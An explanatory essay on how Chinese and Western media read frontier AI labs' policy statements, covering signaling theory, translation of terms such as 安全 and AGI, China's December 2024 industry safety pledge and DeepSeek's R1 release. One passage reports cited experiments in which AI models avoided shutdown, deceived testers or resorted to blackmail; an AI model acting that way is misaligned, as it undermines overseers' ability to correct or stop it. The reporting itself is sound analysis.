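# How Chinese and Western media read the policy statements of frontier AI labs

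## Lab statements, the outlets that carry them and the words that change in translation

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side and DeepSeek and Alibaba on the Chinese side. In their policy statements, they tell the public whether outsiders may download their models, what precautions they take, and how fast they want to move toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Few people in the other country read the original statements. They read a news report, a summary short enough to read on a phone, a think tank's brief or a translation, and someone has already chosen, cut and reworded the text.

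These readings matter because the two governments already distrust each other. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and politicians in both countries talk of an AI race. Officials who believe the other country's labs are moving fast are unlikely to slow their own. Since leading Chinese developers signed a joint safety pledge in December 2024, commentators on both sides have continued to draw such conclusions, only some of them well founded, from company statements.

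### What a policy signal is

A policy signal is a statement or act by a lab from which others infer its intentions on openness, safety or the pace of development. Two readers can infer quite different intentions from the same signal. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a technical report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided not to offer the model to the public because of its skill at hacking, and instead gave access to a chosen group of technology partners. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start before similar abilities reached "actors less committed to responsible deployment."

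Anthropic turned away paying customers for its best product and shared it with partners it picked. One reader concludes that the company is cautious. Another, perhaps in Beijing, wonders whether Chinese labs are the less committed ones, and concludes from Anthropic's choice of partners that an American company has shared a cyberweapon with its friends. Neither reader has a fact wrong, but they began with different beliefs about Anthropic, and its decision did little to change them.

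Readers also have to decide whether a lab's statement reflects the company's intentions or its government's. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about AI, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that adversaries may see close ties between Washington and the labs even where few exist. They cite AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in a 2023 brief on signals in AI that a company's motives may differ from those of its home country.

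### Cheap talk, costly signals and the security dilemma

Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct consequences for the sender, whether or not it is sincere. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why a receiver may learn nothing from it. In his model, state A chooses how much to demand from state B without knowing how ready B is to fight, and B may first announce anything it likes. If A asked for less after a tough announcement, every B would make one, including a B that would never fight, and A could no longer tell them apart. So A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war doesn't change. Sincere warnings can be discounted too. On July 21, 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and Russia did eventually fight. But Germany's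 foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg," and the warning hardly changed the German government's beliefs. A lab that sincerely offers to slow down if its rivals do is also hard to believe, because a lab hoping to gain ground while the others slowed would publish the same offer.

Words can still be informative, though. Fearon himself made an exception for parties that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation. In Trager's (2010) *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threatened state can build arms, look for new allies or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. Harsh language may then provoke a reaction that hurts the speaker, which is a reason not to use it lightly. In Trager's model, even statements that require no sacrifice can change what others believe about a state's intentions.

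A costly signal is an act that a sender without the stated intention would find too expensive to copy. An expensive act that a bluffing lab could afford as easily as an honest one doesn't help observers tell them apart. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished sinking costs, which a sender pays immediately, as when a state mobilizes troops, from tying hands, where the sender pays later if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a promise in front of voters. CSET's brief applied both to AI and added two more. A sender pays installment costs over time, for instance by keeping account of the chips in its data centers. It pays reducible costs up front but may earn them back, for instance by investing in interpretable models. A lab's public promise to test its models is a case of tying hands, so its credibility depends on the penalty for breaking it.

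Patell and Guest see two weaknesses in all such signals when the subject is very powerful AI. First, the sender may become so powerful that sacrifices that are large today will look trivial, so an aggressive sender could behave well for now and break its promises later. Second, the people in charge or their aims may change. Patell and Guest have the American government in mind, but the second weakness also applies to companies, because boards replace chief executives.

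In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates this with the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast and threaten German trade and colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis calls the British half right, because Germany did build its navy against them, but they overlooked how their own looked from Berlin. He explains the dilemma with Rousseau's stag hunt. All the hunters would rather catch a stag together than a rabbit alone, but a hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit does better to leave first, and voicing the suspicion makes everyone more likely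 to leave. The fear of being the only one to cooperate contributes most to the dilemma. American officials can regard chip controls as protection, and Chinese officials can regard a domestic chip industry the same way. Each side then takes the other's policy as evidence of hostility, and the press voices much of the resulting suspicion.

### Chinese outlets and their distance from the government

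Party or government bodies own or run China's state media, but the outlets differ in rank. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, ranks highest, yet foreign analysts read too much into small changes even there. The China Media Project, a research group, counted leaders' names in the paper's front-page headlines and found that Xi Jinping's appearances fell by 14 percent between 2023 and 2025, when foreign newspapers were full of rumors about his position. The calendar of party meetings probably explains the drop, and Xi still had more than three times as many headlines as the premier. The leadership's own meetings are better evidence of its priorities on AI than any newspaper. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, treats study sessions of the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials, as important signals. The April 2025 session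 was the first on AI in seven years.

The *Global Times* belongs to the *People's Daily* and takes a more combative, nationalist tone. It is good evidence of which attacks on the United States the authorities are happy to see in print, but a poor guide to what a ministry will do next. *The Paper* (澎湃新闻) is also state media, but it is a general news site and has reprinted American essays on AI. A reprint there shows that the editors thought the subject safe and interesting, but it is not an endorsement.

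Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) is harder to classify. China Central Television, the state broadcaster, started this social media account in April 2019, during the trade war with the United States. According to the encyclopedia entry *Yuyuan Tantian*, the account first posted as "a female PhD in economics," and an executive of the broadcaster's parent group confirmed only in August that it belonged to the station. He called it a "self-media" (自媒体) brand, a term that normally refers to accounts run by individuals. Readers who see an unfamiliar Chinese account quoting strong views on American labs therefore need to know who owns it before they can judge whether those views are private.

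Commercial technology outlets depend on readers and investors, and their coverage reflects the mood of the industry more than the views of the state. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, which Irene Zhang compiled in November 2025, compares 36Kr (36氪) to the American site TechCrunch and credits it with some of the best original Chinese reporting on the technology business. TMTPost (钛媒体) is strongest on entrepreneurs and large companies. Huxiu (虎嗅) publishes contributions from users as well as its own pieces, so readers need the byline to tell whose view an article presents.

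Most Chinese technology news travels through WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, where anyone can open an official account and send articles to subscribers. Two accounts, AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), specialize in AI. Yang Jing founded AI Era in 2015 while working at an AI association with ties to a ministry. It does little original reporting and mostly publishes repackaged Western stories and accessible accounts of new research. Synced, which also dates from 2015, follows the research more closely. WeChat often restricts comments, so readers move their arguments to Zhihu (知乎), a question-and-answer forum where engineers from Chinese labs write about their own work. None of this is official speech, but AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a study of 61 Chinese articles, suggests that writers at AI Era and Synced may influence policymakers and staff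 at Chinese labs.

Policy institutes are closest to the bureaucracy, though not part of it. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is directly under the industry ministry, and its reports show what technocrats are paying attention to. Alibaba and Tencent run their own research institutes, which are useful for official transcripts of company speeches but less so for impartial judgment. Government officials also listen to some well-connected individuals, who do not make the government's decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, describes how CnAISDA, a Chinese network on AI safety, raised the standing of Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

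Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, commenting in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, finds that papers by experts close to the state commonly study a technology, weigh its benefits and risks, and recommend how regulators might guide it within existing policy goals. Such papers are advice, so an English headline that reports one as "China plans" presents a recommendation as a government decision. It is also a mistake to dismiss the experts as a show for foreigners. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on speeches that scientists gave in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, with no promotion abroad, so whatever the speakers' motives, the people they influenced were Chinese.

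### Censorship and self-censorship

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's top internet regulator, polices online content through regular campaigns and relies on platforms for much of the enforcement. In a spring 2025 campaign on AI, its provincial branches and companies such as Tencent acted against 3,500 small apps and removed millions of items. Many of the targets, such as tools that undress people in photographs, were ones any regulator would pursue. But Colville found signs that Tencent also removed videos explaining how to reach ChatGPT, which Chinese users cannot normally open.

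Editors do most of the cutting earlier, without being ordered to. The ChinaTalk guide has an unusually clear example. 36Kr published an abridged translation of an article by Zilan Qian about why American companies build AI girlfriends and Chinese ones build AI boyfriends. The translator cut the section that linked Beijing's rules for AI boyfriends to low birth rates and to the government's use of the label "leftover women" for the unmarried. The translation still mentioned the stigma, but not who had created it. It also omitted a comparison of American and Chinese regulation and a passage on a Chinese app as a possible security threat to the United States, and it changed Qian's "inside the Great Firewall" to "inside the Great Wall."

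Qian attributed the cuts partly to politics and partly to a translator who found the piece too long, but she could not say which reason explained which cut. The reason is usually hard to determine, because an editor may drop a paragraph on the Communist Party out of fear or because readers came for the technology, and the published text is the same either way. AI Frontiers considers self-censorship more likely than state instruction for the articles it studied, since readers in China can still access the American originals and some outlets do discuss the passages on China. A missing paragraph is therefore weak evidence of a government line, and a Chinese summary of an American lab's essay may seem friendly partly because of what the editor left out.

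### Western outlets and the translators behind them

News agencies such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Bloomberg need a fact and a quotation fast, and newspapers everywhere reprint what they send, so a long Chinese speech may reach most Western readers as a single sentence. The technology press has more room, but its reporters mainly follow products and companies, and few of them read Chinese. Think tanks have time to study a document, but they bring their own expectations to it. None of these organizations faces a censor, but limited space, deadlines and a taste for conflict also keep some material from readers.

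Much of this coverage relies on a handful of translators. Jordan Schneider hosts ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. Bill Bishop's newsletter Sinocism follows the leadership and the official press. Geopolitechs covers Chinese technology policy, and its author has taken part in many dialogues between Chinese, American and European experts. For ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University briefly previews ten Chinese articles, and readers vote on which one he will translate in full, with extra weight for paying subscribers. The candidates in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from summer 2026, included a Xiamen University researcher's argument that American AI giants have become quasi-sovereign powers. The method is open and sensible, but it means that English readers' interests shape the picture of China they get.

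CSET translates policy documents, and its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs Scout, a feed of short English summaries of Chinese technology news. Scout draws on a narrower range of sources than it appears to. In ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a selection of editors' picks from May to July of that year, 14 of the 29 items come from one site, EEFocus. EEFocus is a good source on chip permits but a weaker one on what Chinese labs think about safety.

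Translation is also slow. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* includes guidelines that Chinese authorities published in July 2024 but CSET did not translate until October 2025. Western commentary in the meantime relied on summaries, machine translation or the few analysts who read Chinese.

### Words that change on the way

Chinese uses one word, **安全 (*anquan*)**, for both safety and security. In 2023 the standards committee TC260 issued a draft whose official English title used the phrase "basic security requirements" for generative AI. CSET's translators titled it *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), reasoning that it dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and much less with deliberate sabotage. Either title misleads some readers. A Western reader who sees "AI safety," for example, may think of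 keeping advanced systems under human control. Some of the 31 risks in the requirements, such as biased algorithms and leaked personal data, would be familiar anywhere, but Colville finds violations of "core socialist values," including threats to national unity, at the head of the list. Introducing a later version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's editors wrote that it was primarily about content the party finds objectionable.

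The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, goes further, arguing that Beijing's definition of AI safety puts the regime's security above human wellbeing. That is a largely fair description of the content rules, but applying it to every sentence that contains 安全 would be a mistake, because a Chinese scientist worried about uncontrollable AI has no other word to use.

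**AGI (通用人工智能).** Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most intellectual work people do, though definitions differ. The Chinese term literally means "general artificial intelligence," and translators disagree about how to render it, even within CSET. Its translation team chose "general purpose AI" for Yuan (2025), *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the Peking University scientist Song-Chun Zhu, because it held that Chinese writers usually mean something broadly capable, not humanlike. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also of CSET, took the opposite view in an interview with Kuo, *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*. They said that Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept as AGI, and that authors in the thousands of documents their team had studied used the two terms interchangeably,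 often with "AGI" in parentheses. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three English translations, with the choice depending on context.

Context is the better guide to what a writer means by "AGI." Zhu, for example, requires such a system to complete unlimited tasks, find its own tasks and act on its own values, which is much more than "general purpose" conveys. A huge Chinese "AGI" wiki uses the term more loosely, and Zilan Qian's ChinaTalk article about it is subtitled "Where there's everything but AGI."

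The choice of English word can make a single clause read like a national strategy. In March 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong was titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The Chinese sentence encourages innovation in several kinds of AI and the exploration of development paths for 通用人工智能, the term the post translated as AGI. The mention takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. One reply objected that the phrase had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and probably meant general-purpose AI. The response was that a five-year plan commits resources and affects officials' promotions in a way the earlier document did not. That is a reasonable point about the plan's weight, but it doesn't settle what the term means in the plan.

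Specialists disagree in the same way. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces a continuous interest in AGI from 2017 onward. The analyst Kyle Chan notes in his newsletter, High Capacity, that neither the government's "AI+" program for spreading AI through the economy nor Xi's remarks at the 2025 Politburo session mentioned AGI. An omission at that level is stronger evidence than a phrase deep in a plan, although it cannot rule out unannounced work.

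**Superintelligence (超级智能 or 超级人工智能).** Confusion over this term comes more from who uses it than from how it is translated. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* contrasts the United States, where people in industry, universities and government argue about routes to superintelligence almost daily, with China, where official statements are more cautious. American readers may take a Chinese company's use of the term as a sign of a state goal, while Chinese readers who see it in every American lab's essays may assume that Washington has adopted it as a program. The term also sounds milder in Chinese because 智能 is the "smart" in "smartphone" and 超级 is the "super" in "supermarket", so a hurried reader can mistake 超级智能 for a product slogan.

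In English writing on AI safety, **loss of control** means that people can no longer correct or shut down a system. The Chinese term, **失控** (*shikong*), is an everyday word also used for skidding cars, crowds and rumors. An official who warns of 失控 may mean a rogue system, or fraud and false news spreading faster than regulators can follow, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding sentences. The document's rank also matters. A coalition of regulators, academics and companies produced China's AI safety governance framework, which lists risks with a technical countermeasure for each. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework may serve as a technical reference and a basis for later policy. A warning in such a text shows that the concern has become respectable, but it does not oblige any lab to act.

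**Open source** (开源, *kaiyuan*) strictly means software whose code anyone may inspect, change and reuse. The press in both countries also applies the term to open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though the training data and methods may stay secret. If they do stay secret, "open" suggests more transparency than the company has given. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" policy, which stresses the value of a flourishing open-source ecosystem, and a Western reader may conclude that every Chinese lab releasing a model is carrying out a government plan. But DeepSeek had released its best-known open model that January, seven months before the policy.

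## China's December 2024 industry safety pledge and the Western dispute over what it meant

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (人工智能安全承诺, 2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu AI and a ByteDance subsidiary, as well as DeepSeek, then little known abroad. English readers could easily miss DeepSeek because the English text lists it as "Beijing DeepQuest," a literal translation of its Chinese name.

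CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry, drafted the pledge and released it through the alliance, a consortium the ministry also guides. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer 2025, Carnegie Endowment) attributes much of the pledge's weight to this backing, since Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities.

### The six commitments

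CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which expanded the December 2024 pledge the following July, has Chinese and English text side by side. The English wording of its first five commitments is almost identical to that of the December pledge, so the Chinese version of those commitments is a good guide to what the companies had signed.

Under the first commitment, each company names a person responsible for 安全 (safety or security), sets up a team and manages risk from development through deployment. It takes suitable precautions when it releases a model openly. It also sets its own "risk baselines" (安全风险基线). These should fit "actual needs" in the Chinese text and be "realistic" in the official English version, but neither version specifies where to set them.

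The second commitment is to have testers attack each model to find its faults (red-teaming) before every release or update. For large models, the tests focus on reasoning, decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A hospital or a bank would want such tests, but they have little to do with weapons or AI systems escaping human control.

In the third commitment, companies promise to look out for poisoned training data, which someone has planted to corrupt a model, and to encrypt business data. The English version then has a sentence beginning "Prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models," which a suspicious reader might take for censorship. The translator split a longer Chinese sentence and lost the phrase's connection to the rest, which says that a model must not illegally reveal trade secrets, users' private information or the files they upload.

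The fourth commitment covers the software and hardware that AI runs on, and includes penetration tests and an emergency plan. Here 安全 can only mean security. In the fifth, companies promise to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, for instance in service agreements.

Only the sixth commitment comes near the fears of Western safety researchers. In December the companies promised research into "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in robots and in AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In July 2025 CnAISDA rewrote this commitment, adding the misuse of AI in high-risk settings and dropping the words about uncontrollable elements. CnAISDA also added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes the July text as placing slightly more emphasis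 on preventing frontier risks. This is true of misuse, but the July text is weaker on loss of control.

The official English also addresses foreigners more directly than the Chinese does. In the Chinese text of the July preamble, the signatories hope to win 社会信任 (the trust of society), which the English translates as the trust of "the international community."

### How it compares with Seoul

Seven months before the Chinese pledge, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) resembles the Chinese pledge in its general promises but is far more specific about dangerous models.

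| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before release, with a focus on reliability in everyday sectors |
| Limits | Thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, with reasons and examples | Baselines that each company sets for itself |
| If a model is too dangerous | Do not develop or deploy it | General procedures for reducing risk |
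| Publication | A safety framework by the next summit, in France | Disclosure of safety measures, with no deadline |
| Open release | No specific rule | Appropriate safety measures |

Singer found identical passages in the Chinese pledge and the Seoul commitments, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. In his view, Beijing often issues a domestic version of an idea before joining an international one, as in 2023, when it launched the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration. But he noted that the Chinese companies had not committed to any red lines, and suggested that the government did not want to appear to overregulate AI.

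Official summaries on both sides made the pledges look more alike, or more widely shared, than they were. The British government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, credited "leading AI tech companies including from China" with the promise to hold back dangerous models, although only one Chinese company had made that promise. CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, summarized the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release (承诺在发布前完成指定测试). That summary left out Western labs' promise to stop if the tests went badly.

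### Convergence or censorship

The Western dispute is about how far the two countries mean the same thing by AI safety. Singer wrote of a "surprising consensus" among leading developers on the need for safeguards. His Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan finds that the term 人工智能安全 in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international concerns about extreme risk. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) makes a cautious claim about this change. It reports that "AI safety" in China largely meant content control before ChatGPT. Senior academics close to the government have since begun to warn of catastrophes such as loss of human control, but progress has been slow and mostly confined to scientific experts.

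Colville, of the China Media Project, quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Elmgren and colleagues attribute a narrower claim to Clark, that tests by the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab had become more like American and British ones in the risks they covered and the methods they used. That claim is much easier to defend because it concerns one laboratory's research rather than China as a whole.

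Colville thinks all three are too hopeful. His main evidence is the content rules, which emphasize "core socialist values." Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the standards, which call for red-teaming, as the pledge does. Colville infers that the companies understood "safety" in the pledge as the party does, with political security first.

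He also tried the signatories' chatbots. When he asked in English for exchange programs on Uyghur culture, models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's protection of ethnic traditions. Alibaba's model named some programs but added official ones. Zhipu's model denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process."

These tests show that the companies obey Chinese content law, but they don't show what the companies meant by the pledge. None of the six commitments mentions socialist values, national unity or political speech. The government also didn't need a voluntary pledge to control such content, because it already had a compulsory procedure. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), developers of public chatbots must register them, give regulators access before launch and pass tests against a question bank. By the end of 2024, developers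 had registered 302 systems.

Colville is more convincing about what the pledge leaves open. Its second commitment doesn't say which dangers the red team should look for, so a company could cite the political tests it already runs and claim to have complied. But he is a little unfair to Singer, who used the phrase "strong similarity" to describe the wording of two sets of commitments. Colville presents it as a judgment about how the two communities think, though Singer's talk of a consensus invited that reading.

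The text of the pledge offers little support for either Clark's broad claim or the idea that it is a censorship document in disguise. Most of it consists of ordinary corporate security commitments that a Western bank might also make.

### What the signatories did next

In July 2025, eighteen companies disclosed 43 practices under the six headings, according to CAICT. They described their safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. By January 2026, the number of signatories had grown to 22. But CAICT still described testing whether the disclosures were true as future work, so outsiders had to rely mainly on the companies' own accounts.

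The same report is the best evidence of what the organizers mean by 安全, and it partly supports both Sheehan and Colville. CAICT discusses false information and content that crosses political or legal lines, but it also describes loss of control in Western terms, including models that deceive their testers or resist being switched off. It cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of trials.

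Its examples of company practice are less encouraging. CAICT cites Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property to show how a developer sets basic limits, but it cites OpenAI to show how one handles frontier risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The report was written to advertise Chinese practice, so CAICT would presumably have used a Chinese example for frontier risks if it had had a good one.

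In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, neither of which was among the seventeen signatories, published the clearest Chinese counterpart to a Western safety framework. It set out a detailed process for managing frontier risks and came with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on strategic deception or on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The lab used test software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The work brings Chinese safety research closer to Western research, but the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

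Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments, the July framework. A reader replied under the article that the framework was only a plan for later work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just reported on its original promises. The reply is anonymous, but the published framework names CnAISDA's members as its initiators and lists no company signatories. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had changed its position.

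Sources also disagree about whether Chinese companies have kept their Seoul commitments. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). In October, Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a scorecard published a month later by the Future of Life Institute, reported that Zhipu, by then called Z.ai abroad, had published a framework and was putting it into practice. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Zhipu may have published late, or the two sources may differ on what counts as fulfillment.

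The institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) placed Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with major gaps in their risk disclosures and safety frameworks. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were in the same lower group, so nationality alone does not explain the ranking.

Some signatories pursued the research they had promised. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Ant Group and Tsinghua University published a five-layer security framework in 2026 for OpenClaw, an AI agent whose popularity had worried the Chinese authorities. The framework fits the sixth commitment well, though it deals more with attacks on agents than with agents escaping control. Outsiders were also watching more closely. Concordia AI launched a new version of its risk monitoring platform in July 2026 and announced in *AI Safety in China* that several models had crossed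 a key threshold.

By then Western safety commitments had weakened too. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described company safety frameworks as having "weak teeth" and gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and the French lab Mistral. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at specified danger levels. Those promises were the largest difference between the Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge, so a Chinese reader could now fairly question their value.

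### What a Western reader could infer

The Seoul commitments had a deadline, so observers could at least notice when a framework was missing. The Chinese pledge has no deadline, common threshold or penalty. A lab with no interest in safety could have signed it and given up almost nothing, so it gave Western readers no good reason to believe that DeepSeek would withhold a dangerous model. In February 2026, the state-run newspaper China Daily reported that the *International AI Safety Report* had highlighted the pledge, which added to its prestige but not to the evidence that companies were keeping it.

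The pledge is better evidence about the government than about the companies, which would have found it awkward to refuse an invitation from the ministry's own academy. It shows that officials close to AI policy were willing to borrow from an international safety agreement and put Chinese companies' names on the result. Regulation may follow. CAICT officials led the alliance's work on an earlier self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to its recommendations. A reader in early 2025 could reasonably have expected more testing and disclosure requirements, though not necessarily any on catastrophic risk.

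Statements that the ministry did not organize are a better basis for judging a particular lab. The Seoul organizers approached Chinese companies before their summit, and Zhipu agreed to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed by November 2025, perhaps because they were reluctant to join a foreign-led scheme. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed it, and neither had any corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

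## DeepSeek's open release of R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on January 20, 2025, the month after it signed the Chinese safety pledge. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance on par with OpenAI's o1. The company released the code and the trained weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. For its earlier models, V2 and V3, it had put only the code under that license and written its own terms for the weights, as a member of an open-source forum pointed out in *DeepSeek-R1*.

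DeepSeek also invited customers to train their own models on R1's outputs, a practice called distillation that OpenAI's terms of service forbid. It published six smaller models distilled from R1. But it kept its training data private, so R1 is open-weight but not strictly open source.

### What Liang Wenfeng had said

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, rarely talks to the press. Before R1 he had given two long interviews to 暗涌Waves, an offshoot of the business site 36Kr. In the first, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said his hedge fund was starting an AI company because his team had already succeeded in finance and AGI was probably one of the hardest things it could try next, and he offered no commercial reason.

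The second interview is from July 2024, and ChinaTalk published an English translation, *Deepseek*, before R1's release. The interviewer asked how a company could protect itself if it gave its inventions away. Liang answered that secrecy gives only brief protection, since even OpenAI's closed approach couldn't stop others from catching up. He said that DeepSeek's protection was its team and what the team had learned, that the company lost nothing by publishing, and that engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one." When the interviewer mentioned that OpenAI and the French lab Mistral had both started open and later closed, Liang replied that DeepSeek would not become closed.

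Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, expected AGI in two, five or ten years, and certainly within his lifetime. He was more worried about American chip bans than about money. He said that China had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions, and that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation. ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions curiosity about AGI but neither safety nor the stakes for humanity.

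Liang was talking to Chinese readers, some of whom he hoped to hire. Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub, said in *DeepSeek*, a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, that there is always a recruiting element when Liang speaks. That is a reason to discount his warmest remarks, but the engineers who joined because he promised to stay open would be the first to notice if he broke that promise.

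### The Sputnik moment

Little of this reached most American readers. The country took about a week to notice R1, and on January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment." Sputnik was a Soviet government satellite, so the comparison suggests a state program to readers who don't know about Liang's hedge fund. The Columbia Journalism Review observed that much of the media coverage also treated the release as a geopolitical event. Donald Trump was less alarmed than Andreessen's phrase implies. Smith, in *Dario Amodei + DeepSeek’s New Burdens*, quotes him calling R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry but also saying that a cheap open model could be a good thing.

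DeepSeek's cost figure caused a lot of confusion. Fortune (2025) reported a claim by Liang that DeepSeek had built its latest model for under $6 million, or 3 to 5 percent of what OpenAI was reportedly spending on its next one. Some experts suspected that the claim was an exaggeration or a lie. The figure in DeepSeek's paper was the cost of training V3, the model on which R1 is based, and left out the far larger cost of the research behind it. Only readers who mistook it for the cost of catching up with OpenAI had to conclude that DeepSeek had performed a miracle or was lying.

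Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told CJR that the mainstream press commonly assumes every Chinese company and engineer is trying to beat America. The DeepSeek researchers she followed on X were discussing technical problems with their American peers and seemed proud of a scientific result. She said the assumption survives because reporters write about US-China rivalry without hearing from Chinese founders, who avoid English-language media for fear that anything they say will become part of that story.

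Some commentators went further and, as Xu complained, tried to fit DeepSeek into a Chinese national strategy for AI. They had some grounds for this, since Beijing had promoted open-source software since the early 2000s to reduce its dependence on companies such as Microsoft, and had praised it in its five-year plans. But ChinaTalk's January 31, 2025 article *DeepSeek* found that the top-level plans discussed open source for software generally, not for AI specifically.

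The evidence from Beijing also counts against a plan. Singer and Sheehan describe China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by the success of their own developers. Outsiders don't know what the leaders expected, but the circumstances are consistent with surprise. DeepSeek had no outside investors or government contracts, and Liang had tried and failed to raise venture capital. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek* that people in China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. The release dates were also poor for a propaganda campaign. V3 appeared the day after Christmas and R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, when, as Xu remarked, nobody in the West was paying attention to anything else.

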